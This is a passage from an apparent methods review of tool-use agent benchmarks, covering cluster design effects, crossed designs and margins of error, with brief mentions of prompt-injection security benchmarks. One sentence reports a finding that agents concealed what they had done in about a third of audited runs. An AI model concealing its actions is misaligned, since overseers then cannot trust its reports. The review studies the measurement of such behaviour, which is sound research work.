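Three agents scored higher on the base tasks than on the originals, and the fourth scored about the same. All four scored 24 to 34 points lower on the harder versions. This suggests that hardening accounts for the drop here too, and that new tool sequences don't necessarily lower scores.

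The evidence is limited, and Keren and colleagues call the results preliminary. They ran each model once on each set, and the 24 original tasks are a separate, small sample. DeepSeek-3.1's score doubled on the base tasks, so those tasks may be easier. The paper also gives no coverage figures for the AppWorld tasks, so it is unclear how much more varied they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash were the targets during hardening, although the other two agents also did much worse on the harder versions.

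### Gaps inside a source

The coverage results show that a source dataset can support far more tool sequences than its original tasks use. The airline environment's tools allow at least 133 pairs of consecutive calls, but its 50 original tasks used only 20 of them. A derived benchmark that keeps the same environments can fill such gaps with little extra work.

The effect of varying tool sequences depends on the environment. The airline's tools work on a shared database, so a new sequence can act on existing bookings or on added records. FTRL's tools mostly return stored answers to particular sub-questions. Calling them in a new order would rarely produce a meaningful task unless someone also rewrote the tools, so CCTU's source probably offers fewer new sequences worth testing.

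TASTE can't cover what its source leaves out, so τ^c-Bench still has only the airline, retail and telecom domains. Barres and colleagues say that adding a domain still relies heavily on human experts. In March 2026, Sierra, the company where they developed τ²-Bench, added banking to τ³-Bench by building a new environment with 698 internal documents. Agents have to search these for the right policy, and sometimes for tools that appear nowhere else, which a new sequence of airline tools wouldn't have tested. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and about 40% when it received the exact documents it needed.

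## How much independent evidence do recombined test cases supply?

Pairing existing material enlarges a benchmark with little effort. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests the security of tool-use agents by pairing each of 17 user requests with each of 62 adversarial instructions, which gives 1,054 test cases. The tools came from ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark with 330 tools in 36 toolkits. Only 17 of those tools suited the user's side of the test, and Zhan and colleagues made one request for each, so ToolEmu determined the number of user requests.

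*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired tasks in the same way within four simulated environments. Its 97 user tasks and 27 adversarial goals gave 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security tests. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has four versions of each of its 110 base tasks, for a total of 440. The versions differ in whether they give full details and whether they include a hint about which tool to use first.

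The larger numbers are correct counts of test cases, but they are a poor measure of how many different things the benchmark tests. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of several safety benchmarks and lists base tasks separately from variants and combinations. Its table gives both the 97 and the 629 for AgentDojo, and shows that the 250 tasks in another benchmark, MobileSafetyBench, come from 110 scenarios. It also reports that its own 268 cases come from 55 types of shared resource in 175 configurations.

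### Clusters and the design effect

A *cluster* is a group of test cases that share an origin, such as one base task, so an agent tends to pass or fail them together. An agent that misunderstands one of AgentHarm's base tasks will probably do badly on all four versions, so the fourth result adds less information than the first. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision as the related cases.

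Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. For clusters of equal size,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of cases / design effect

Here *m* is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, results within a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, so every case counts as an independent case. If ρ is 1, all the cases in a cluster have the same result, so each cluster counts as one case.

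The table applies the formula to AgentHarm and to *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which uses 600 requests made from 60 originals to test whether agents break EU law. The values of ρ are assumptions.

| ρ | AgentHarm: 440 cases, 4 per cluster | EU-Agent-Bench: 600 cases, 10 per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 338 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 176 | 109 |
| 1 | 110 | 60 |

EU-Agent-Bench has more cases than AgentHarm but fewer originals, so it supplies less independent evidence when ρ is 0.1 or above. *EU-Agent-Bench* accounts for this by treating the 60 originals as clusters when it calculates confidence intervals. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) similarly groups AgentDojo runs that share a base case.

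*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that the design effect is an approximation, but also shows that even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size as clusters grow. With ρ at only 0.1, clusters of 25 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

CLASHBENCH shows how easily an analysis can overlook clustering. Xie and colleagues report that agents concealed what they had done in 31.9% of audited runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.0–32.9%. An interval that narrow implies roughly 9,000 independent runs, but the runs came from at most 268 cases, or about 34 runs per case. If the within-case correlation ρ were 0.1, the margin for generalising to new cases would be about ±2 percentage points instead of ±1.

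### How strong is clustering in practice?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for three question-answering benchmarks with and without adjusting for clusters. In RACE-H and DROP, a cluster is a set of questions about the same passage. In MGSM, it is one math question in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from the published figures and the formula above.

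| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Increase in standard error | Implied ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 0.09 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 0.28 | about 710 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 0.54 | about 1,030 |

Clustering was much stronger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90 and the effective sample size was only 127–133. Accounting for clustering widened the 95% margin of error for a model scoring 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, which left the three leading models statistically indistinguishable.

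These benchmarks test question answering, not tool use, so their values of ρ don't transfer directly to agents. But they show that ρ can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and that calculating it requires the results for each case, not just the number of cases.

### When every request meets every instruction

Each InjecAgent case belongs to two clusters, one of 62 cases with the same user request and one of 17 cases with the same adversarial instruction. Statisticians call this a *crossed design*, and the simple design effect doesn't account for it.

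Suppose the results vary for three reasons: some user requests make failure more likely, some adversarial instructions do, and the rest of the variation is specific to each pairing. Let *u*, *a* and *e* be their shares of the total variance, adding up to 1. With *U* requests and *A* instructions,

variance of the average score = total variance × (u/U + a/A + e/(U × A))

and the effective sample size is 1 divided by the expression in brackets.

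Zhan and colleagues don't report these shares, so the following calculation assumes 10% for user requests, 30% for adversarial instructions and 60% for the remainder:

0.10/17 + 0.30/62 + 0.60/1,054 = 0.00588 + 0.00484 + 0.00057 = 0.01129

1 / 0.01129 ≈ 89

Under these assumptions, the 1,054 cases give about as much precision as 89 independent ones. For a result near 50%, the 95% margin would be ±10 points instead of ±3. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small numbers of requests and instructions. The 60% share adds very little because it averages out over 1,054 pairings.

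The answer depends heavily on the assumed shares.

| User requests | Adversarial instructions | Remainder | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 44 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 89 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 217 |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 595 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,054 |

With the original shares, the formula also implies that adding user requests would help more than adding adversarial instructions. Doubling the instructions to 124 would add 1,054 cases and raise the effective sample size from 89 to 116. Doubling the requests to 34 would add the same number of cases but raise it to 124, and would require writing 17 requests instead of 62 instructions. Adding instructions alone could never raise the effective sample size above 17/0.10 = 170.

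With the same shares, AgentDojo's 629 tests would have an effective sample size of about 67, mainly because each environment has only five to nine adversarial goals. Any similarity among tasks in the same environment would reduce that number further.

Crossing instructions with requests can still help find an instruction that succeeds only alongside a particular request, which a smaller set of pairings might miss. This is the benefit of combinatorial coverage, and it doesn't require the cases to be independent.

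### CCTU's margins of error

CCTU has no crossed design, and each of its 200 cases starts from a different FTRL question. The simplest assumption is therefore that the cases are independent. For a success rate *p* on *n* cases, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPT-5.2 had the highest perfect solve rate in the CCTU paper, at 18.17%. The margin of error is ±5.3 points, or a range of about 13% to 23.5%. On the 50 single-hop cases, the model scored 24.67%, with a margin of ±12 points.

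Margins this wide weaken some of the paper's conclusions. Ye and colleagues illustrate how complexity hurts performance with GPT-5.2, which scored 14.67 points lower on parallel multi-hop cases than on single-hop ones. The margin for that difference is almost 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 29 points. The conclusion that no tested model was close to reliable is much safer, since even the top of the interval for the best score is below 25%.

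The cases may not be fully independent either, because they share authors, a pipeline and a set of topics. If the 28 topics acted as clusters of about seven cases with a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size would fall from 200 to 124 and the margin would rise to ±6.8 points. This is an illustration, since the paper gives no results by topic. Anyone who runs a model on CCTU could estimate ρ from the model's result on each case.

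### Why three runs don't settle the matter

Ye and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.03 points for GPT-5.2's score over the three runs. Together with the average, this implies that the runs passed 34, 36 and 39 of the 200 cases. The standard deviation measures how much the score changes when the same model repeats the same cases. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with different cases, so it is not a margin of error.

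GPT-5.1's results show the difference most clearly. In thinking mode, its perfect solve rate on the parallel single-hop cases was 16.00% with a standard deviation of 0.00, so it passed eight of the 50 cases in every run. The margin of error for its solve rate on similar cases is still about ±10 points.

NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in results and estimate each question's difficulty.

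Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how repeated runs and additional tasks each affect uncertainty. Their framework has three levels: scenarios, which are sets of tools with a starting state; tasks within a scenario; and repeated attempts at a task. For *M* independently chosen tasks with *N* attempts each,

variance of the average score = (τ² + w/N) / M

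Here τ² is the variance in the true success rate across tasks, and *w* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

The three CCTU runs give a rough estimate of both terms for GPT-5.2, with τ² at about 0.117 and *w* at about 0.032. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between cases, so extra attempts at the same case help very little.

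| Test | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 200 cases, run once | ±5.3 points |
| 200 cases, run three times | ±4.9 points |
| 200 cases, run any number of times | no less than ±4.7 points |
| 600 different cases, run once | ±3.1 points |

The second and fourth tests both involve 600 attempts, but 600 different cases would give a much more precise estimate of performance on similar tasks.

Treating every attempt as a separate task can make a small test look far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The average score was 48%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, and adding attempts kept reducing that figure even though there were still only 20 tasks.

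Repeated runs of each task help measure a model's consistency, which a single run can't show. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five scenarios, but its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts didn't change significantly. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

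### Comparing two models

Readers usually want to know which of two models is better. Separate margins of error are a poor guide to this because the models tend to fail on the same cases. Comparing them case by case removes much of this shared variation.

Suppose agent A passes 36 of 200 cases and agent B passes 30. If A passes every case B does and six more, the split is 6–0, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the agents were equally good. If they have only eight passes in common, A alone passes 28 and B alone passes 22, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. The totals are the same in both situations, so a reader needs the paired results to know which one applies.

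Miller recommends publishing the difference between models, its paired standard error, and the correlation between their scores on individual questions. The paired standard error follows from the other figures:

SE of difference = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × correlation × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>)

In thinking mode, GPT-5.2's perfect solve rate on CCTU was 3.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. Based on the margins for a single run, the margin of error for this difference is ±7.3 points if the two models' results are uncorrelated, ±5.1 if their correlation is 0.5, and ±3.3 if it is 0.8. The lead would therefore be convincing only if the two models passed almost the same cases. The CCTU paper doesn't report the correlation.

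Pairing doesn't remove the effect of clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much the gaps between neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard depended on subject. The median design effect for nine pairs was 1.88, but two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5 because particular subjects accounted for most of the gap. Such a lead could disappear in a test with a different mix of subjects.

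### Does CCTU's "evaluation surface" make up for its size?

Ye and colleagues are partly right that CCTU's many constraints and long prompts help make up for its small number of cases. The 200 cases contain about 1,400 constraints and 820 sub-questions, which the program checks individually. The results can show that a model usually respects the required order of tools but ignores limits on their number, which a single pass-or-fail result would not show.

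These checks don't make the headline scores more precise, however, because each case contributes only one pass or fail to the solve rate. The long prompts may make a case harder, but a case with 12 constraint types has the same weight as one with four.

Someone could instead score each constraint separately and report the share a model obeys. The 1,400 constraints would still form clusters of about seven, so the effective sample size would be 500 if ρ were 0.3. ρ could well be higher, because failures in CCTU can cause other failures. For example, a model that uses up its tool calls early can't make the later calls that another rule requires.

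A partial score of this kind could give a more precise average than an all-or-nothing score, but it would measure something different. An agent that obeys six of seven constraints in every case scores 86% on constraints and zero on completed tasks. More checks also don't make the estimate for a single type of constraint more precise. Rules about the order of tools can appear in at most 100 cases, so a violation rate near 50% for those rules would have a margin of at least ±10 points.

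The "evaluation surface" argument therefore supports using CCTU to diagnose failures. It doesn't show that CCTU's scores are as reliable as those from a larger test, or that CCTU covers more kinds of task.

### How many tasks are enough?

The answer depends partly on the decision an evaluator needs to make. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) uses published results to find how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to reach the conclusion about two agents that the full benchmark would give.

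For each pair of agents, a program revealed the existing task results in hundreds or thousands of random orders. At each stage, it calculated one agent's lead on the tasks revealed so far, then resampled those tasks to test how stable the lead was. It reached a conclusion only if at least 95% of the resamples agreed and the tasks covered every group in the benchmark roughly in proportion. Otherwise, it left the comparison unresolved.

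Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it led to the wrong conclusion at most 5% of the time in either direction, led to a conclusion without adequate coverage at most 5% of the time, and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The table shows the smallest sufficient share of tasks for three sizes of lead. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are subsets of SWE-bench, and nearly half of Verified's tasks come from one software project, Django.

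| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench series | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | Not reached at 95% | 55% | 35% |

About 88 AppWorld tasks were enough to reproduce most of the benchmark's comparisons between agents, so a small test can be enough to choose between them. However, no fixed number or percentage of tasks worked for every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks rarely produced a wrong conclusion, but only because 94% of comparisons remained unresolved.

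The choice of tasks mattered as well as their number. Running the cheapest quarter of the τ-bench tasks cost 11.5% as much as running them all, but never covered the three domains adequately. In five comparisons, the full benchmark showed one agent more than 5 points ahead, and the cheapest tasks did not show that lead in four of them.

Huang states that these results describe completed benchmarks, not future tasks. Huang treats the full benchmark's conclusion as correct, so a run of all the tasks would be right by definition, and a run of 90% already includes most of the results it is checked against. The same analysis of CCTU could show that 100 cases give the same ranking as 200, but not that 200 are enough to rank models on tool use in general.

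### What resampling can't show about a single source

Resampling estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the cases in a benchmark. It can repeat or omit cases, but it can't produce a kind of task that the benchmark lacks. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about repeated runs, which "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

The standard formula for clusters also fails if the whole source is one cluster. It sums the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, and with only one cluster those deviations cancel out. The calculated standard error is then approximately zero, wrongly suggesting that the score is exact, even though one source provides no information about how much scores vary between sources.

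Researchers can estimate this variation when a test has several groups of tasks. In the comparison of the two Qwen models, the improvement ranged from 3.9 points in the retail scenario to 14.5 in banking support. Treating the five scenarios as a sample of business settings gives an average improvement of 9.0 points, with a 95% margin of ±4.7. A test with only banking support would not have shown that the improvement was much smaller elsewhere.

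Even small differences between sources can matter more than the number of cases. Suppose that 5% of the variation in results comes from the choice of source. For estimating average performance across many possible sources, 200 cases from one source have an effective sample size of about 18, and adding more cases from that source could never raise it above 20. Fifty cases from each of four sources would have an effective sample size of about 58.

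The 5% is an assumption, and a single-source benchmark can't supply the real figure. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) similarly concludes that leaderboard comparisons describe only the agents compared, unless there is a defined population to sample from or a good reason to treat new entries as similar to the old ones. For CCTU, the ±5 points applies to new cases like FTRL's. We would need results from other sources to know how well the scores hold for other tool-use tasks.

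## Do results from one source carry over to others?

Most evidence on how results vary between sources comes from studies with a different aim, such as testing whether training on one kind of task helps with another. The studies differ in what they change, and few separate the effect of changing the source from the effects of changing the task or scoring.

### One codebase, several tasks

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software, takes its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 projects. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that 231 tasks (46%) come from Django, a framework for building websites, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx and one from Flask. Dividing 1 by the sum of the projects' squared shares gives 3.9, so for averaging out differences between projects, the 12 are worth about as much as four projects of equal size. A more even mix is possible, since the largest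 projects in SWEE-Bench supply only nine tasks each, according to *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025).

The projects also seem to differ in how well their tests detect a bad fix. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 28% of scikit-learn tasks, 44% of Django tasks and 82% of Astropy tasks.

If training on tasks like these makes a model better at programming in general, it should also help with other work on Django's code. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested this with 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) from one version of Django. They used each method in three tasks:

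- **Generation:** the model writes the missing method from a description and the rest of the file.
- **Completion:** the model gets the first half of the method and writes the rest.
- **Repair:** the model gets a file with one broken method, along with the resulting error messages, and has to find and fix it.

To score the answers, they first replaced each method with a dummy that returned nothing and noted which of Django's tests failed. A model's version had to pass all those tests. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems unrelated to Django.

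They tested seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents fixing software problems. The table shows by how many percentage points each model's score differs from its base model's.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
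| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified, but on the other four tests their scores fell in 18 cases and rose in only 10. Six of the seven got worse at repair, the task most like the one they had trained for. Six got slightly better at generation, but each model had one attempt per method, so differences of a few points could be chance. The first four models share a base model, so an unusually good or bad result for that base model would affect all four rows.

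Some of the declines have little to do with programming ability. About 47% of the new failures on the Django tasks came from answers in the wrong format. SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation, largely because it wrapped its code in markers that the scoring program couldn't read.

The Django tasks also required a single reply, whereas the models had trained to work in many steps with tools. When Shibaev and colleagues ran two of the 32B models in an agent framework with a limit of ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B completed 39.6% of the generation tasks and its base model only 8.6%. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, about the same as the base model's 64.1% in a single reply. Shibaev and colleagues take these results as further evidence against a general improvement in coding. But the results show that the training did carry over to a new task when the model could still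 work in steps with tools.

In a second experiment, they trained two base models on one Django task at a time, using 3,180 other methods. Each model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it had trained for. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in five. All three Django tasks used the same codebase and scoring, so changing only what the model had to do was enough to keep most of the improvement from carrying over.

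Stronger models not tuned for these tests also had uneven results. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were within two points of each other on generation and completion, but GPT-5 was almost 19 points ahead on repair.

This design keeps the codebase fixed and changes the task. It shows that a shared source isn't enough for results to carry over, but it can't show whether an agent that fixes problems well in Django would also fix them well in other projects. Testing that would require the same task in different codebases.

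### Training on FTRL and testing elsewhere

Ye and colleagues changed the source as well as the task. They trained small models on FTRL's 2,215 training cases and tested them on its 200 test cases and three other benchmarks. ToolHop contains questions that need several dependent look-ups, τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and RoTBench tests tool use with different amounts of added noise.

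The table shows scores before and after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rates each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The RoTBench column gives the share of cases where the model chose the right tool and filled in all its inputs correctly.

| Model | FTRL test set | ToolHop | τ-bench | RoTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.97 → 46.78 | 11.99 → 29.68 | 5.91 → 6.91 | 15.43 → 18.95 |
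| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.76 → 49.20 | 25.80 → 26.63 | 16.74 → 25.43 | 21.33 → 21.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 23.48 → 49.54 | 28.54 → 38.93 | 10.13 → 23.35 | 22.19 → 27.05 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 29.97 → 51.82 | 24.19 → 38.26 | 13.74 → 24.26 | 20.67 → 22.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 29.52 → 38.58 | 40.70 → 40.50 | 16.43 → 28.91 | 20.38 → 22.95 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 32.96 → 43.36 | 40.10 → 41.64 | 18.87 → 31.70 | 20.29 → 21.43 |

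Seventeen of the 18 scores on outside benchmarks rose. This is good evidence that models learn something from FTRL that is useful beyond its own questions, especially because τ-bench requires conversations with users and the training included none.

The size of the gain varied greatly. Qwen2.5-7B gained one point on τ-bench by passing three of the 50 airline tasks instead of two, while its retail result stayed at nine of 115. The published score is the average of the two domain percentages, so one more airline task adds a full point. Qwen3-14B without reasoning passed four more airline tasks and 15 more retail tasks.

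ToolHop is a less independent check than τ-bench, because Ye also led the work on ToolHop, and both ToolHop and FTRL build tools for multi-hop questions. In the version of ToolHop that requires tool use, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 11% to 44%, a larger gain than on FTRL's own test set. The average in the table is lower partly because it also includes a version in which the model answers without tools.

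### Why the gains can't be compared directly

Qwen2.5-7B gained 20.8 points on FTRL and 1.0 on τ-bench, but the ratio of these gains isn't a measure of how much of the improvement carried over, because the two benchmarks are scored differently. FTRL gives partial credit by combining the share of tool calls that solved a sub-question with the share of sub-questions solved, while τ-bench gives credit for a task only if the agent gets everything right.

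Suppose a task has five steps and the agent succeeds at each one independently.

| Success rate per step | Change in partial-credit score | Change in tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 40% | +10 points | 0.2% → 1.0% |
| 80% → 90% | +10 points | 33% → 59% |

The same gain in partial credit raises the completion rate by less than one point in the first row and by 26 points in the second. A weak model can therefore improve substantially while its all-or-nothing score barely changes. Dividing each gain by the starting score doesn't make the gains comparable, because the starting scores are also on different scales.

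Averaging across benchmarks raises a similar problem because the result depends on how each one is weighted. Ye and colleagues report that their trained 8B and 14B models beat the strongest closed models on average. But that average covers eight measures, three from FTRL's own test set and only one from τ-bench. If the four benchmarks count equally, with FTRL represented by its combined score and RoTBench by the mean of its three measures, Claude 4.0 Sonnet leads the best trained model by 44.7 to 40.4.

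Rankings are easier to compare because they don't depend on each benchmark's scale. After training on cases from the same pipeline as FTRL's test set, Qwen2.5-7B beat Claude 4.0 Sonnet on that test set by 46.78 to 42.59, but Claude led on τ-bench by 50.22 to 6.91. Claude had no such training, so the FTRL comparison favours Qwen. A score from one source is most likely to mislead when only one of the models has trained on data from that source.

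Results from models without FTRL training give a fairer comparison of the benchmarks. Ye and colleagues tested 15 such model configurations. The rank correlation between their scores on FTRL's test set and on τ-bench is 0.50, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlation is 0.30 with ToolHop and 0.14 with the RoTBench measure in the table. These estimates are imprecise because there are only 15 configurations, several from the same model family. Even if all 15 were independent, the true correlation with τ-bench could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

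Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of the 15 models on FTRL but third on τ-bench. It seems to have answered many FTRL questions without calling any tools, which would give it full marks for precision but none for completeness. Its low rank may therefore reflect FTRL's requirement that models use tools more than how well the model uses them.

### More tools or more tasks?

A developer with a limited budget can create many tasks for a few tools or a few tasks for many tools. To study this choice, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models on different mixes of data (*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, 2026).

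The SynthAPI pipeline uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write simulated apps, such as a shop or a music service. Each app has a database and tools that can read and change the data, with a median of 144 tools per app. The pipeline then writes tasks and checks, and a stronger model solves each task so that the smaller models can imitate its solution. The full collection has 64 apps and 458,752 tasks.

Szot and colleagues tested the models on AppWorld and on new SynthAPI apps. To put the two on a common scale, they calculated

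normalised score = (score after training − score before) / (best score of any trained model − score before)

and averaged the results. This avoids adding raw points from different tests, but the scale depends on which models they trained. Half of the average also comes from apps made by the same pipeline as the training data.

With a fixed total of 64 to 512 tasks, spreading them over only eight apps worked best. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly better. The small set of apps running out of things to practise doesn't explain this, because even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of a typical app's tools.

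The formula that Szot and colleagues fitted to their results helps to explain the switch. For the model with 9 billion parameters, it is

predicted score = σ(−0.25 + 0.236 × log<sub>2</sub>(A × S × D)) × σ(−0.41 + 0.495 × log<sub>2</sub> T)<sup>1.46</sup>

where A is the number of apps, T the number of tasks per app, S the number of starting databases per task and D the amount of data in each database. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first part sets a ceiling, which more apps and more varied data raise. The second part determines how close the model gets to that ceiling, and it depends only on the number of tasks per app. With S = 1 and D = 2, the formula gives these scores:

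| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

When 512 tasks are split across 64 apps, each app has only eight tasks, which is too few to benefit from the higher ceiling. At 4,096 tasks, eight apps have almost reached their ceiling of 0.67.

Szot and colleagues tested the formula on larger training runs that they hadn't used to fit it. Its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. They also found a similar switch at about 1,024 tasks in SimSAT, another synthetic dataset. They caution that the full formula may not hold for other pipelines.

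Results from RandomWorld seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) generated tasks by chaining tools whose inputs and outputs fit together, then having a language model describe each chain as a request. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 tasks with 556 tools, and repeated the training with a quarter of the tasks, a quarter of the tools, or both. Their own test set has 276 tasks with tools that didn't appear in training.

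| Tools | Tasks | RandomWorld test | ToolQA, hard questions | NESTFUL, correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 12,000 | 53.6% | 6.3% | 30% |
| 556 | 3,000 | 34.8% | 5.6% | 29% |
| About 140 | 12,000 | 52.9% | 7.3% | 30% |
| About 140 | 3,000 | 29.7% | 5.9% | 29% |

Cutting the tasks lowered the score on RandomWorld's own test by 18.8 points, while cutting the tools lowered it by only 0.7. Neither cut made much difference on the two outside benchmarks, so an evaluator using only the RandomWorld test would have overestimated how much cutting the tasks matters on the other two.

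Szot and colleagues kept the total number of tasks fixed and changed how they were spread, whereas removing tasks from RandomWorld also reduced the total amount of training, so the rows with the same number of tasks give a closer comparison. Quadrupling the number of tools added 0.7 points with 12,000 tasks and 5.1 points with 3,000. This suggests that tools matter more when there are fewer tasks, the opposite of the SynthAPI result. But the margin of error for each difference is about ±8 points, so the trend could easily be due to chance.

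The tools also differ. Each SynthAPI app has its own database, and its tools depend on one another. A RandomWorld tool returns a random value of the right type, such as a price or the name of a month. All RandomWorld tools build on the same 73 basic types, so removing three-quarters of the tools may remove little variety.

The training method also affects how well results carry over. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on simple location and calculation tasks in a simulated environment, using imitation of correct solutions for some models and reinforcement learning for others. They then changed one feature at a time. When the topic changed from address queries to medical registration but the underlying steps stayed the same, accuracy fell markedly for the models trained by imitation and less for the others. Both kinds did much worse when the tools had to run in the reverse order.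 Szot and colleagues trained by imitation and Sullivan and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this comparison, which is another reason their results might differ.

### What training results can say about tests

These studies show that the variety of a source affects what a model learns from it. They don't show how well a test set from that source measures ability. Eight apps might be too few to train a good agent but enough to compare two agents, if the same apps are difficult for both. The reverse is also possible.

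The SynthAPI results for individual apps are more direct evidence about testing. Szot and colleagues trained models on two sets of 32,768 tasks, one with 32 apps and many tasks per app, and the other with 64 apps, more varied databases and fewer tasks per app. They tested the models on four new apps, with 25 tasks each. The table shows the 4B model's success rates.

| New app | 32 apps in training | 64 apps in training | Difference |
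|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 50% | 64% | +14 |
| Messaging | 51% | 74% | +23 |
| Finance | 60% | 36% | −24 |
| Music | 44% | 50% | +6 |
| Average | 51.3% | 56.0% | +4.8 |

Someone who tested only the finance app would conclude that the first set was much better for training. If the four apps are treated as a sample of possible apps, the average difference of 4.8 points has a 95% margin of error of about ±32 points. Part of this spread is chance, since each app has only 25 tasks. The 9B and 27B models did better with the second set on all four apps, so which set is better doesn't always depend on the app.

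### Building the environment around the task

FTRL's pipeline builds each set of tools around a question people have already written. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured the effect of a related choice, that of giving an agent only the files an expert selected for its task.

They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records a real company had donated. Two experts with more than ten years of experience wrote eight tasks based on real events, such as assessing a product's shelf life. Each expert chose a set of files for every task. The agents worked either with one of these sets or with everything an employee in the relevant job could see. The experts' sets had a median of nine files, while some employees could see 775. The tasks, agents and scoring rules were the same in both conditions.

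Across 192 runs with three agents, the results were:

| | Expert's files | All the employee's files |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The difference in criteria passed is 8.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6. Hua and Lian conclude that the difference comes from finding the evidence, because agents that found it performed about equally well in both settings. Selecting the files in advance removed much of the searching that the job normally requires.

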